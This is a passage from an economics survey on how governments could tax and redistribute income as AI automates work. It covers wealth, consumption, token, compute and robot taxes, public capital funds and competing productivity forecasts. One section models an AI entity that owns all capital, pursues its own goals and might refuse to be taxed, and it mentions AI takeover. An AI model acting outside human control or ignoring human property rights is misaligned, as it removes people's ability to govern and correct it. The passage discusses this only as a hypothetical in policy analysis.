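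A wealth tax is also badly suited to taxing rents, because it takes a larger share of ordinary returns than of exceptional profits. A 2 percent tax takes 40 percent of the yearly return on an asset that earns 5 percent, but only 10 percent of the return on one that earns 20 percent. In *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, Timbeau (2026) adds that founders may avoid funding rounds and stock market listings if these set the value on which they owe tax. He would instead tax capital gains when owners sell their assets, give them away or die.

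The two sides also disagree about revenue. Zucman's team estimated that the tax would raise up to €20 billion a year. *The proposed tax on France's highest net worths could reduce the deficit*, by seven economists including Aghion and Gollier, puts the figure at €5 billion.

The National Assembly rejected Zucman's tax in late 2025. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, almost double its valuation a year earlier, but this doesn't show how it would have fared under the tax. Zucman expects France to adopt his proposal eventually, and candidates are likely to argue about it in the 2027 presidential election. Aghion has since proposed a compromise, cutting inheritance tax for people who give part of their estate to foundations that fund innovation, research and new industry.

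### Why a profit tax may leave automation unchanged

In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a profit tax has no effect on what firms do. The firms decide how many workers to replace with AI, and they don't invent anything.

Suppose seven firms sell the same product. A task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers only 30 percent of the lost pay and spends half of any income on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Each firm bears a seventh of that, or $5. The setup cost per task starts near zero and rises by $1 for each additional percent of tasks automated. Each firm automates until the setup cost reaches $65, the $70 saving minus its own $5 loss, which happens at 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 and stop at 35 percent.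 Because each firm ignores the sales it costs the others, owners earn lower profits and workers earn lower incomes than they would under a joint decision.

A 30 percent profit tax reduces the saving, the lost sales and the setup cost by 30 percent each, so the firm still profits from automating the same tasks and stops at 65 percent. As with the research-deductible tax, this result depends on firms being able to deduct every cost. If they could not deduct setup costs, each would keep only $45.50 of the $65 and would stop at 45.5 percent.

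Spending the revenue on a basic income would not change the result either, because it raises sales by an amount that no firm's layoffs affect. Giving money only to displaced workers would help. If these workers recovered 65 percent of their lost pay instead of 30 percent, the gap between what firms do and what would be best for all firms together would fall from 30 percentage points to 15. In the model, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely.

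In the basic version, owners spend none of their profit on the industry's product. In the example, if owners spent half of their profit on it, each firm would bear more of the sales losses it causes, but it would still automate about 61 percent of its tasks, far above the 35 percent that would be best for the firms jointly. Across a whole economy, much of the profit would become demand for other things, such as data centers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse with many industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in the others, but they do not model this. They also write that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

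### When machines do the research

In the Aghion–Howitt model, a profit tax does harm only by driving people out of research. In the earlier variant where machines innovate for free, human research ends once the machines produce an innovation about every five years, so the tax can no longer reduce it. A 50 percent tax would then raise 10.5 percent of GDP, close to the cost of the $12,000 payment, and growth would stay at 3.8 percent.

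The tax slows growth sharply if it comes too early. When machines innovate only once every 13 years, people still do about half of the innovating, and the economy grows 3.0 percent a year without a tax. A 50 percent tax drives all human innovators out of research and cuts growth to 1.4 percent. A government following this model would keep the rate low, or allow deductions, until machines had taken over most research.

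Jones's case for low top tax rates would also weaken, since it depends on how hard inventors work. Aghion told the Financial Times that he is optimistic about growth partly because AI automates work in producing ideas as well as goods, but he worries that the large technology companies' hold on AI could stifle that growth.

Machine research costs money, and a profit tax could discourage it more than it discourages human research. When people leave research, wages fall, which makes the remaining research cheaper and reduces the tax's effect. The price of computing may not fall in the same way. Suppose competing firms buy computing at a price that rises only as fast as the economy's productivity, and without the tax their machines produce an innovation every four and a half years. A 30 percent profit tax without deductions would then cut the rate of innovation by 37 percent and lower growth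 from 4.0 to 2.5 percent.

Letting firms deduct their computing costs would avoid this but leave almost nothing to tax. Competing firms would spend 20.5 percent of final output on computing to earn profits of 21 percent, so only 0.5 percent of output would be taxable. The remainder is this small because investors in such a fast-growing economy accept a tiny cash income while their shares rise in value.

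## Which tax bases remain when wages shrink

Innovation profits alone cannot pay for a large transfer, because taxing them either raises little or slows growth. The rest must come from broader tax bases, but AI may shrink the broadest one, wages. Korinek and Lockwood study what could replace wages as a tax base at two stages of automation. In stage 1, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

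### The most a wage tax can raise

A higher wage tax brings in more from each hour of work, but people then work fewer hours. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the rate that raises the most revenue is

τ = 1/(1 + εs)

where s is the labor share and ε is the percentage by which people work more when take-home pay rises by 1 percent. At that rate the tax raises s/(1 + εs) of GDP. With ε = 0.5, the results are:

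| Labor share | Revenue-maximizing rate | Revenue, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46 |
| 40% | 83% | 33 |
| 20% | 91% | 18 |
| 5% | 98% | 5 |

The wage tax rate that raises the most revenue rises as the labor share falls, because hours of work matter less for output, but the revenue still goes to zero as the labor share does. A government would want to stay well below these rates because they reduce output. With a labor share of 60 percent, a 77 percent tax lowers GDP by 36 percent in the model. US taxes raise about 25 percent of GDP in total, and no wage tax could raise that much once the labor share is 20 percent.

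### Consumption as the main base

A consumption tax collects money whenever people spend, whether they earned it as wages, received it as profit or inherited it. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings and will earn $400,000 over the rest of her working life. Leaving interest aside, under a 25 percent consumption tax her $500,000 buys goods that cost $400,000 before tax. A 20 percent tax on her wages and savings would also leave her with $400,000. In general, a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and existing wealth. If her wages disappear, a wage tax raises nothing, while the consumption tax still raises $20,000 from her savings.

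A 25 percent consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving, because a saver pays the same rate whether she spends the money now or in thirty years. If savings earn 5 percent a year, a 50 percent tax on the return cuts what she can spend after thirty years by 51 percent, which discourages investment in machines. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government can replace any tax on normal returns with a higher consumption tax, adjust the wage tax, and leave everyone at least as well off. The proof assumes that people can save and borrow freely. Households that cannot save would gain nothing from better returns but would still bear part of the cost of the change, and many of them are the people a large transfer is meant to help.

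Once nobody earns wages, a consumption tax can even out living standards without discouraging work. Suppose two people live off their capital, one spending 90 a year and the other 10. A 100 percent consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, changes their consumption to 70 and 30. A 900 percent tax changes it to 54 and 46. Real governments could not go nearly so far, because people would evade the tax or switch to things it does not cover. A tax on goods raises the price of a dishwasher but does not tax the time someone spends washing dishes by hand. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see more reason than today to tax some goods at higher rates than others. If evasion or politics limits the consumption tax, they find the best policy adds a tax on capital income, including normal returns.

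By one calculation, a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes, since tax revenue is 25 percent of GDP and consumption is about two-thirds. Adding a transfer of 11 percent of GDP would raise the rate to 54 percent. At that rate, a $12,000 payment buys goods worth about $7,800 before tax. To preserve the payment's buying power, the government would have to raise it to almost $20,000 and the tax to about 65 percent. Pensions would need a similar increase.

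In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the economist Matthew Weinzierl says he thinks this change would be less disruptive, because most rich countries already have value-added taxes and, in the United States, deductions for saving already make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in their final version and credit him. Weinzierl also expects an economy made rich by AI to need only relatively low rates. That would be true only if public spending, including any transfer, grew much more slowly than GDP.

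### When AI systems keep the output

A consumption tax raises little if people consume only a small part of output. This could happen if a few owners of AI companies already had all they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems controlled the capital themselves. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which one AI entity owns all capital. Each year it uses part of its resources for its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of the remainder for people to live on, and the rest becomes next year's capital.

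The government's problem resembles harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. Let β be the weight people put on next year's well-being compared with this year's. If they value every 1 percent increase in consumption equally, however rich they are, then well-being over all years depends on τ through

ln τ + β/(1 − β) × ln(1 − τ)

The first term is the gain from a larger harvest, and the second is the loss from slower growth in all later years. Their sum is highest at τ = 1 − β, so people who discount the future by 4 percent a year should take 4 percent, whatever goals the AI pursues.

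Suppose the AI starts with 100 units of capital, which become 120 after a year's production and its own spending:

| Yearly tax | People receive in the first year | Capital left | Growth of capital and harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 115.2 | 15.2% |
| 11% | 13.2 | 106.8 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 24.0 | 96.0 | −4.0% |

The 4 percent tax pays people less than the 11 percent tax for the first 14 years and more after that. Korinek and Lockwood get 11 percent for the same economy if they assume that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, because waiting for a very rich future is then less worthwhile.

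The 4 percent rate cannot be compared directly with today's corporate tax rate, because it applies to the capital itself as well as to what the capital produced. In the example, the tax of 4.8 is 24 percent of the year's net gain of 20.

Weinzierl separates two cases that the harvesting model combines. If people still control the AI, he sees little difficulty in taxing it, because most countries already tax dividends, interest and profits. He thinks they do so partly so that citizens will see the economic system as legitimate, and legitimacy would matter more if AI owners became vastly richer. If people do not control the AI, he asks why it would let them tax it. In the model, the AI pays any tax rate and never hides its capital. Growiec and colleagues exclude AI takeover from their survey of policies, since an AI that ignored human property rights could also ignore human taxes.

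### Eight taxes

| Tax | What it falls on | Can the base leave the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Wages | Rarely |
| Corporate profit | Normal returns and pure rents together | Yes |
| Consumption | Spending from wages, rents and existing wealth | Only if people shop or move abroad |
| Land and other fixed factors | Pure rents | No |
| Compute | Mostly normal returns on chips and data centers | Yes, especially new data centers |
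| Tokens | Spending on AI output | Not if the tax depends on where the customer is |
| Robots | Mostly normal returns on machines | Yes, along with the factory |
| Wealth | Normal returns and pure rents | Yes, if owners move |

Federal payroll taxes raise about 5.7 percent of GDP, and they give firms a reason to automate even when automation wastes resources. With a 10 percent employer payroll tax, a worker who earns $50,000 costs the firm $55,000, so the firm would switch to an AI service that costs $52,000. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers how to close this tax gap, and notes that a tax office would struggle to measure the "pay" of an AI worker. Its alternatives include a tax on companies' use of AI and a tax on AI profits above a threshold, which might require companies to put their AI business into a separate subsidiary.

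Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing business use of AI in stage 1. They rely on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax what consumers buy but not what firms buy from each other. If a bakery pays a tax on AI bookkeeping, it may go back to a method that costs more before tax, and bread then takes more resources to make. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax the bakery pays on bookkeeping and taxing only the bread. Replacing the payroll tax with a consumption tax would also stop the firm from switching to the $52,000 service, and the government would not need to measure AI use.

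Corporate income tax brings in about 1.3 percent of GDP. Deductions for depreciation and interest nearly exempt the normal return, so the tax falls on rents more than its name suggests. Korinek and Lockwood think its institutions could later be used to tax AI entities, since corporations are already taxpayers that are not people. But the tax would have to change, because harvesting means deliberately taxing part of the normal return.

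Land is the classic base for a tax on pure rents, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of income. Even a tax that took all of it would pay for less than half of a transfer worth 11 percent of income. The supply of rare earth deposits, which Korinek and Lockwood mention, is less fixed than it looks, because companies might find more if the rents were high enough. Growiec and colleagues also discuss taxing electricity, which tax offices could measure with existing meters, although a data center can move to a country with cheaper power.

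Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and companies usually charge by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) urges researchers to prioritize token taxes and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce them. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to final customers. A fixed tax per token would become punitive as prices fell. After OpenAI's 92 percent price cut, a tax equal to 10 percent of the old price would have been 125 percent of the new one. A tax on the value of sales avoids this, but would raise little at current sales. A 10 percent tax on all of OpenAI's recent revenue of $10 billion a quarter would bring in $4 billion a year, or about 0.01 percent of American GDP.

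Because Growiec and colleagues expect income to shift from software to hardware, they consider a token tax the least effective tool in the long run. In the short run, it could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax of the same size, because ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than ownership of other capital.

A country that imports AI could raise much more tax revenue if AI did most of the country's work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain as such a country. A levy on the value of AI used there raises about 3.7 percent of output, and a withholding tax on profits that foreign owners take home raises about 3.9 percent. Neither figure changes when most of the servers move abroad, because the taxes depend on British customers and payments. The corporate tax raises nothing in any of these runs. The levy raises less if AI companies respond by supplying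 less. Even without that response, it would pay for only about a third of a transfer costing 11 percent of GDP.

Economists disagree about compute taxes. Korinek and Lockwood treat chips as ordinary capital that investors can add to, so they think a tax on chips in stage 1 would discourage useful investment. Growiec and colleagues think that after full automation only policies aimed at hardware, such as chips and robots, would reduce inequality. Their framework takes saving and investment largely as given, so it leaves out the lost investment that concerns Korinek and Lockwood. The disagreement is therefore about how much a tax would reduce investment, which neither paper estimates for AI hardware. Today's tax base is small compared with the cost of a universal transfer. A 10 percent tax on the $755 billion that the Wachters expect the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 would raise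 roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP, even if the tax didn't reduce that investment and all of it took place in the United States.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which governments would cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on later profits because they would have to pay before building.

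Competing estimates of the revenue from the proposed French wealth tax range from about 0.2 to 0.7 percent of French GDP a year. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a one-time levy on existing wealth is better than a yearly tax on its return, because owners cannot undo saving they have already done. Korinek and Lockwood set the levy aside as impractical because it resembles expropriation and investors would fear a repeat.

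### How high a robot tax should be

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to replace the revenue from workers who lost their jobs. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) find that the tax isn't needed for this purpose, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. They favor a temporary robot tax because the government cannot set income tax according to whether a worker does routine work.

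Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and a routine worker $20, and the government supports anyone who earns $800 a week. The routine worker needs 40 hours to earn that much, but the engineer needs only 8. If the support is too generous, the engineer will cut their hours to qualify, which limits how much the government can offer. Robots make engineers more productive and replace routine workers, so a robot tax narrows the gap between their wages. If the wages became $95 and $21, the engineer would need almost 9 hours to match the routine worker's weekly pay, and cutting hours to qualify would be slightly less attractive. The government could then give routine workers a little more support.

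In the full model, people choose an occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. The best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. It drops to zero once the workers who chose routine jobs before the change have retired. Continued support for routine workers would lead fewer young people to train for non-routine work. The policy depends on a promise to end the tax, which would be hard to keep because in every later decade the government would again want to tax robots to help the routine workers of the day.

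In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) calculate how high a robot tax should be from evidence on how robots affected American wages, without specifying how firms combine robots and workers. Their April 2022 version puts the tax at 3.78 to 6.42 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022), an MIT News article about the published study, reports 1 to 3.7 percent. The calculated tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is growing, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. Werning says that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

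Both studies use the tax to change wages, and it would raise little revenue. A 5 percent tax on equipment purchases worth 2 percent of GDP raises 0.1 percent of GDP. The case for the tax also weakens once few people earn much from work. Korinek and Lockwood cite a study by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that found that steering technology toward helping workers stops working when labor has lost most of its value.

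### Whether growth protects revenue

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that governments do not need new tax bases. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) starts with tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, a labor share of 57 percent and a 17 percent tax rate on wages. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year, and to keep revenue below that level, it would have to reach about 21 percent by the tenth year. ITIF considers such a decline close to implausible because the share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

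The result depends heavily on the growth rate. ITIF used average GDP growth from 2004 to 2024 without stating the figure, but its results imply about 4.5 percent a year. That matches nominal growth, and inflation also raises what a government has to spend. With 2 percent growth, the labor share would have to fall only to 39 percent by the tenth year.

ITIF also compares revenue with the first year's dollar amount, although many public costs rise with incomes. In its example, $4.7 trillion is 17 percent of GDP at the start and about 11 percent in the tenth year. If spending kept pace with GDP, the government would be short by about 6 percent of GDP. As a share of GDP, revenue in ITIF's model falls as soon as the labor share does.

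A third assumption makes ITIF's case look weaker than it is. The calculation subtracts the tax on lost wages but adds no tax on the capital income that replaces them. If the government collected 12 percent of that income, the share of profits that the corporate tax takes today, each dollar that moved from wages to capital would reduce revenue by 5 cents instead of 17. With 2 percent growth, revenue in the tenth year would be slightly above its starting level even if the labor share fell to zero, but it would be only about 14 percent of GDP. Growth can therefore pay for existing programs whose costs rise with prices, but not for a transfer that rises with average income.

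Shifting taxes from wages to capital works only if owners receive the new capital income inside the country. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) simulates an average OECD country and allows for profits that go to AI companies abroad. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favorable scenario and falls by up to 15 percent in the least favorable. With support for displaced workers included, the fall is as much as 28 percent. The paper presents these scenarios as tests of assumptions, not revenue forecasts.

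ITIF warns that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment in AI and research. Korinek and Lockwood agree when the tax falls on normal returns, but their main proposal is a consumption tax, and the warning doesn't apply to that.

### Ways of paying the money out

The right form of payment depends on how many people still work. LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026) reports a lecture in which Aghion called for education and competition policy, and for flexicurity, the Danish-style income insurance he also recommended in his Nobel lecture.

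Income insurance works well when few people are out of work at once. Suppose it pays people without jobs 80 percent of the average wage, funded by a contribution from the wages of people with jobs. If 5 percent of the workforce is out of work, the contribution is about 4 percent of wages. It rises to 20 percent of wages if 20 percent of the workforce is out of work, and to 80 percent if half is. After full automation, total wages would be too low to fund the insurance, and there would be too few jobs to retrain people for.

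Weinzierl, too, wants to keep people working and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to help societies adjust. He suggests negative tax rates, which top up what people earn, for meaningful work that pays little today and for new jobs that public investment might create, for example in space. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work in which Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that a payment should require work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or a structured day. Otherwise people are better off receiving the money and deciding for themselves whether to work.

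The value of a basic income also depends on which tax pays for it. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model 17 world regions in which automation speeds up tenfold. Capital's share of American income reaches 60 percent by 2060, and GDP in 2050 is 75 percent higher than it would otherwise be. They add a basic income of $5,000 a year per adult on top of existing programs. With a progressive income tax or a value-added tax, the bottom 76 percent of earners gain considerably and everyone above them loses. This lowers GDP in 2050 by 2 to 3 percent.

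Benzell and Ye call the loss of output insignificant, but it is about as large as the cost of the program. Paying $5,000 to each of 265 million adults would cost 4.6 percent of today's GDP, and less than 3 percent of a GDP that is 75 percent larger. Some of the output is lost because people chose more leisure, so the loss overstates the harm to them.

If one country pays for the same basic income with a corporate tax, every group is worse off, because companies in the model can move abroad and take the tax base with them. The rate would also have to be very high. American domestic profits are 11.1 percent of GDP, so raising 4.6 percent of GDP would take 41 percent of them, on top of what companies already pay. Benzell and Ye think international agreement on corporate taxes would make this option more attractive.

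Prettner and Strulik (2020), in *Innovation, automation, and inequality*, add redistribution to a model in which research drives growth. The original Aghion–Howitt model has no redistribution. In their model, high-skilled workers complement machines, low-skilled workers compete with them, and people choose whether to get a degree. Growth raises the number of graduates, lowers the labor share and increases inequality. Standard policies can have unintended effects on inequality, growth and welfare, whether they are funded by a progressive wage tax or a robot tax. In an earlier version, *The lost race against the machine*, they also find that faster growth itself promotes inequality.

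These side effects arise because education and technology respond to policy. A tax on high wages makes a degree less rewarding, and a tax on machines makes inventing them less profitable. Prettner and Strulik (2019) find that raising low-skilled incomes is difficult under these conditions, and that even an education subsidy can reduce education, depending on who pays for it. Their model clearly divides workers into those who gain from machines and those who lose, so it applies to partial automation. Once machines can also replace graduates, a tax that discourages people from getting degrees does less harm.

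### Giving people capital instead of cash

Growiec and colleagues favor either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in income-earning assets, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. In the invented country of 1,000 people, capital income rises from $40 million before AI to $120 million afterwards. A tenth of all capital, shared equally, would pay each person $4,000 before AI and $12,000 after, and parliament would not have to approve the increase. A basic income could rise just as fast, but only if the law tied it to capital income, and Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

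People must not be able to sell their stakes, or the shares would soon become concentrated again. Some plans would have large companies give shares to a public fund. Growiec and colleagues describe one that would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

Benzell and Ye also simulate a program they call universal basic capital. It pushes low- and middle-skilled Americans under 35 to save more and pays each of them a $500 yearly subsidy, funded by general taxes. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain, but GDP is 0.5 percent lower by 2050 and 5 percent lower by 2100, because taxes rise and people with more savings work less. Much of the extra saving also goes abroad. The simulation is evidence about subsidized saving and does not test a plan that gives people shares in companies.

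A government could also buy shares for a public fund. If the fund earns 6 percent a year and GDP grows 2 percent, the government can spend about 4 percent of the fund each year and the fund will still keep pace with GDP. Paying out 11 percent of GDP a year would take a fund worth 2.75 times GDP, or 84 percent of the whole capital stock in Nayebi's calibration. A smaller fund is more realistic. If the government contributed 1 percent of GDP a year for twenty years, the fund would be worth about 30 percent of GDP and could then pay out 1.2 percent of GDP a year.

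Korinek and Lockwood see public funds that hold shares in AI companies mainly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the returns stay modest, but wages remain the main source of income and tax revenue. If AI displaces workers and enriches shareholders, the fund's value rises just when revenue from wage taxes falls. The protection depends on when the government buys. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so a fund that pays market price earns an exceptional return only if AI companies do better than expected. If the government waited until AI's success was obvious, it would be making an ordinary investment. Companies could instead promise in advance to share extraordinary profits through windfall clauses, but these promises are voluntary.

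### When foreigners own the machines

In most countries, foreigners could own much of the AI capital, and a tax on domestic owners would miss their income. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) shows how ownership changes what households gain from automation. Suppose automation creates rents of 10 a year in an economy with 200 of capital. If domestic households own all of them, the rents add 5 percentage points to the yearly return on savings. If households own a fifth, the rents add 1 point, and the other 8 units leave the household sector. In Bayraktar's unfavorable scenario, which combines concentrated ownership, heavy job losses and fast obsolescence, automation leaves households with less consumption and capital than they would have had without it. In a scenario with broader ownership and larger productivity gains, it leaves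 them with more. He places the United States near the boundary between the two, using current data on AI adoption, investment and share ownership. He chose several key parameters to build the scenarios and did not estimate them.

Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can leave a country's people poorer while making the country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere. Their framework leaves out income from the country's own investments abroad, which a government can influence. If foreign companies make $50 billion a year in profit from AI in a country that cannot tax them, a public fund that owns 5 percent of those companies is entitled to $2.5 billion of it, plus 5 percent of what they earn everywhere else.

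## How the models enter forecasts of growth and public budgets

ITIF's claim that growth will protect tax revenue depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes. Forecasters often use a short formula from the task model to estimate how much AI will add to growth, and budget experts apply tax and spending rules to growth rates of this kind. Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion have both used the formula, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

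### From tasks to a growth rate

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 1 percent of all costs in an economy, and AI makes it 27 percent cheaper. The economy saves 0.27 percent of its costs, so it can produce about 0.27 percent more with the same workers and machines. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, a saving raises TFP in proportion to the task's share of the economy, and this is accurate for small improvements.

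In 2024 Acemoglu used this rule to add up the savings that AI could bring over ten years:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that firms can profitably give to AI × saving in labor costs × labor's share of the value of those tasks

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an interactive tool, compares both with the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which run to 2030:

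| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
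| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues measure cost savings in logarithms, so their 0.80 means that the cost of a task falls by 55 percent. Acemoglu multiplies the exposed share, the profitable share, the cost saving and the labor share to get a gain of 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel's gain is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent. Their exposed share is 3 times his, their profitable share 2.2 times and their cost saving 1.5 times, which together make their gain about ten times as large. The labor shares are nearly equal and explain little of the difference.

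The largest difference is in what counts as exposed to AI. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether AI could significantly shorten the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Abilities such as reading comprehension are useful in many tasks that AI may not shorten, so this method may count too much work as exposed. Their source also measures a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

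Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about profitability. They and Acemoglu both start from research on computer vision, which found that at current costs, using AI would be profitable in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade, which amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. Changing only this input would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66 to 1.4 percent.

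Acemoglu estimates cost savings by averaging a 40 percent gain in one experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer service agents. He leaves out an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent because it tested a very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it, and count the customer service gain as 25 percent because it grew over the first few months. Both estimates treat higher output per hour as an equal cut in cost, which overstates the savings. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs 29 percent less per unit. With that correction, the ten-year gain is 0.5 percent for Acemoglu and 4.9 percent for Aghion and Bunel, still a difference of about nine times.

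All of these experiments tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, so even Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the cost saving may be too low for the systems firms will use in the 2030s. The highest inputs in their range give 1.24 points a year.

### What the two sides say in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expects a total factor productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade. Acemoglu gave a figure of that size in 2024, in an estimate that allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

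In May 2026 Aghion still used an estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year for AI's contribution to productivity growth, according to WBJ's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion* (2026). In September he told a conference in Shanghai that 0.68 is a minimum. He kept that estimate for tasks and added at least 0.4 points a year for new ideas that AI helps people find, which the 2024 calculation had deliberately left out. This brought the total to 1.08, according to 紫牛新闻's *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026).

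Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth rises by 1.3 percentage points. If it has the same effect as information technology had in the United States around 2000, the increase is 0.8 points. These comparisons avoid the disputed inputs, but they assume that AI is comparable to those technologies.

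Other estimates fall between the two sides or above them. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarizes an industry-by-industry version of Acemoglu's method, which gives labor productivity growth of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates 1.8 points based on how people already use current models, according to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. His estimate assumes that the time savings gradually spread across the whole economy.

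National statistics cannot yet settle the dispute. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Both forecasts imply a small effect at that stage, because Aghion and Bunel also expect the gains to arrive with a delay.

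### The official baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that under current law federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues use this projection as the starting point for four AI scenarios. In the baseline, TFP in nonfarm businesses grows 1.1 percent a year on average. CBO attributes 0.1 percentage points of this growth over the coming decade to AI and has not published a figure for later years.

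Nonfarm businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP, so 0.1 points of productivity growth in that sector adds about 0.075 points for the whole economy, close to Acemoglu's 0.07. If Aghion and Bunel are right instead, productivity will grow about 0.6 points a year faster over the next decade than the official projection assumes.

Dynan and colleagues add either 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses, which is roughly 0.4 or 0.75 points for the whole economy. Aghion and Bunel's extra 0.6 points falls between those two figures, but they expect the boost from automating tasks to end once firms have adopted AI, while Dynan and colleagues assume theirs lasts thirty years. After thirty years, Dynan and colleagues' extra TFP reaches about 12 percent in the slower case and 25 percent in the faster one, compared with about 6 percent for Aghion and Bunel, so even the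 slower case is optimistic about the long run.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Fall in debt, % of GDP | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains shared in proportion | 0.5 points | Everyone | +16% | 39 | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | Top fifth, from work and capital | +16% | 49 | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Top fifth, from work and capital | +16% | 49 | 126 |
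| Capital takes all the gains | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 49 | 126 |
| Same growth, top earners' labor shares in the gains | 1 point | Top fifth, from work and capital | +35% | 94 | 81 |

Debt ends up below today's level only in the last row. Dynan and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and assume in each that Congress changes nothing.

### Why faster growth lowers debt

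In the scenario where everyone gains in proportion, faster growth lowers debt relative to GDP by 39 points. Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of these. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2.

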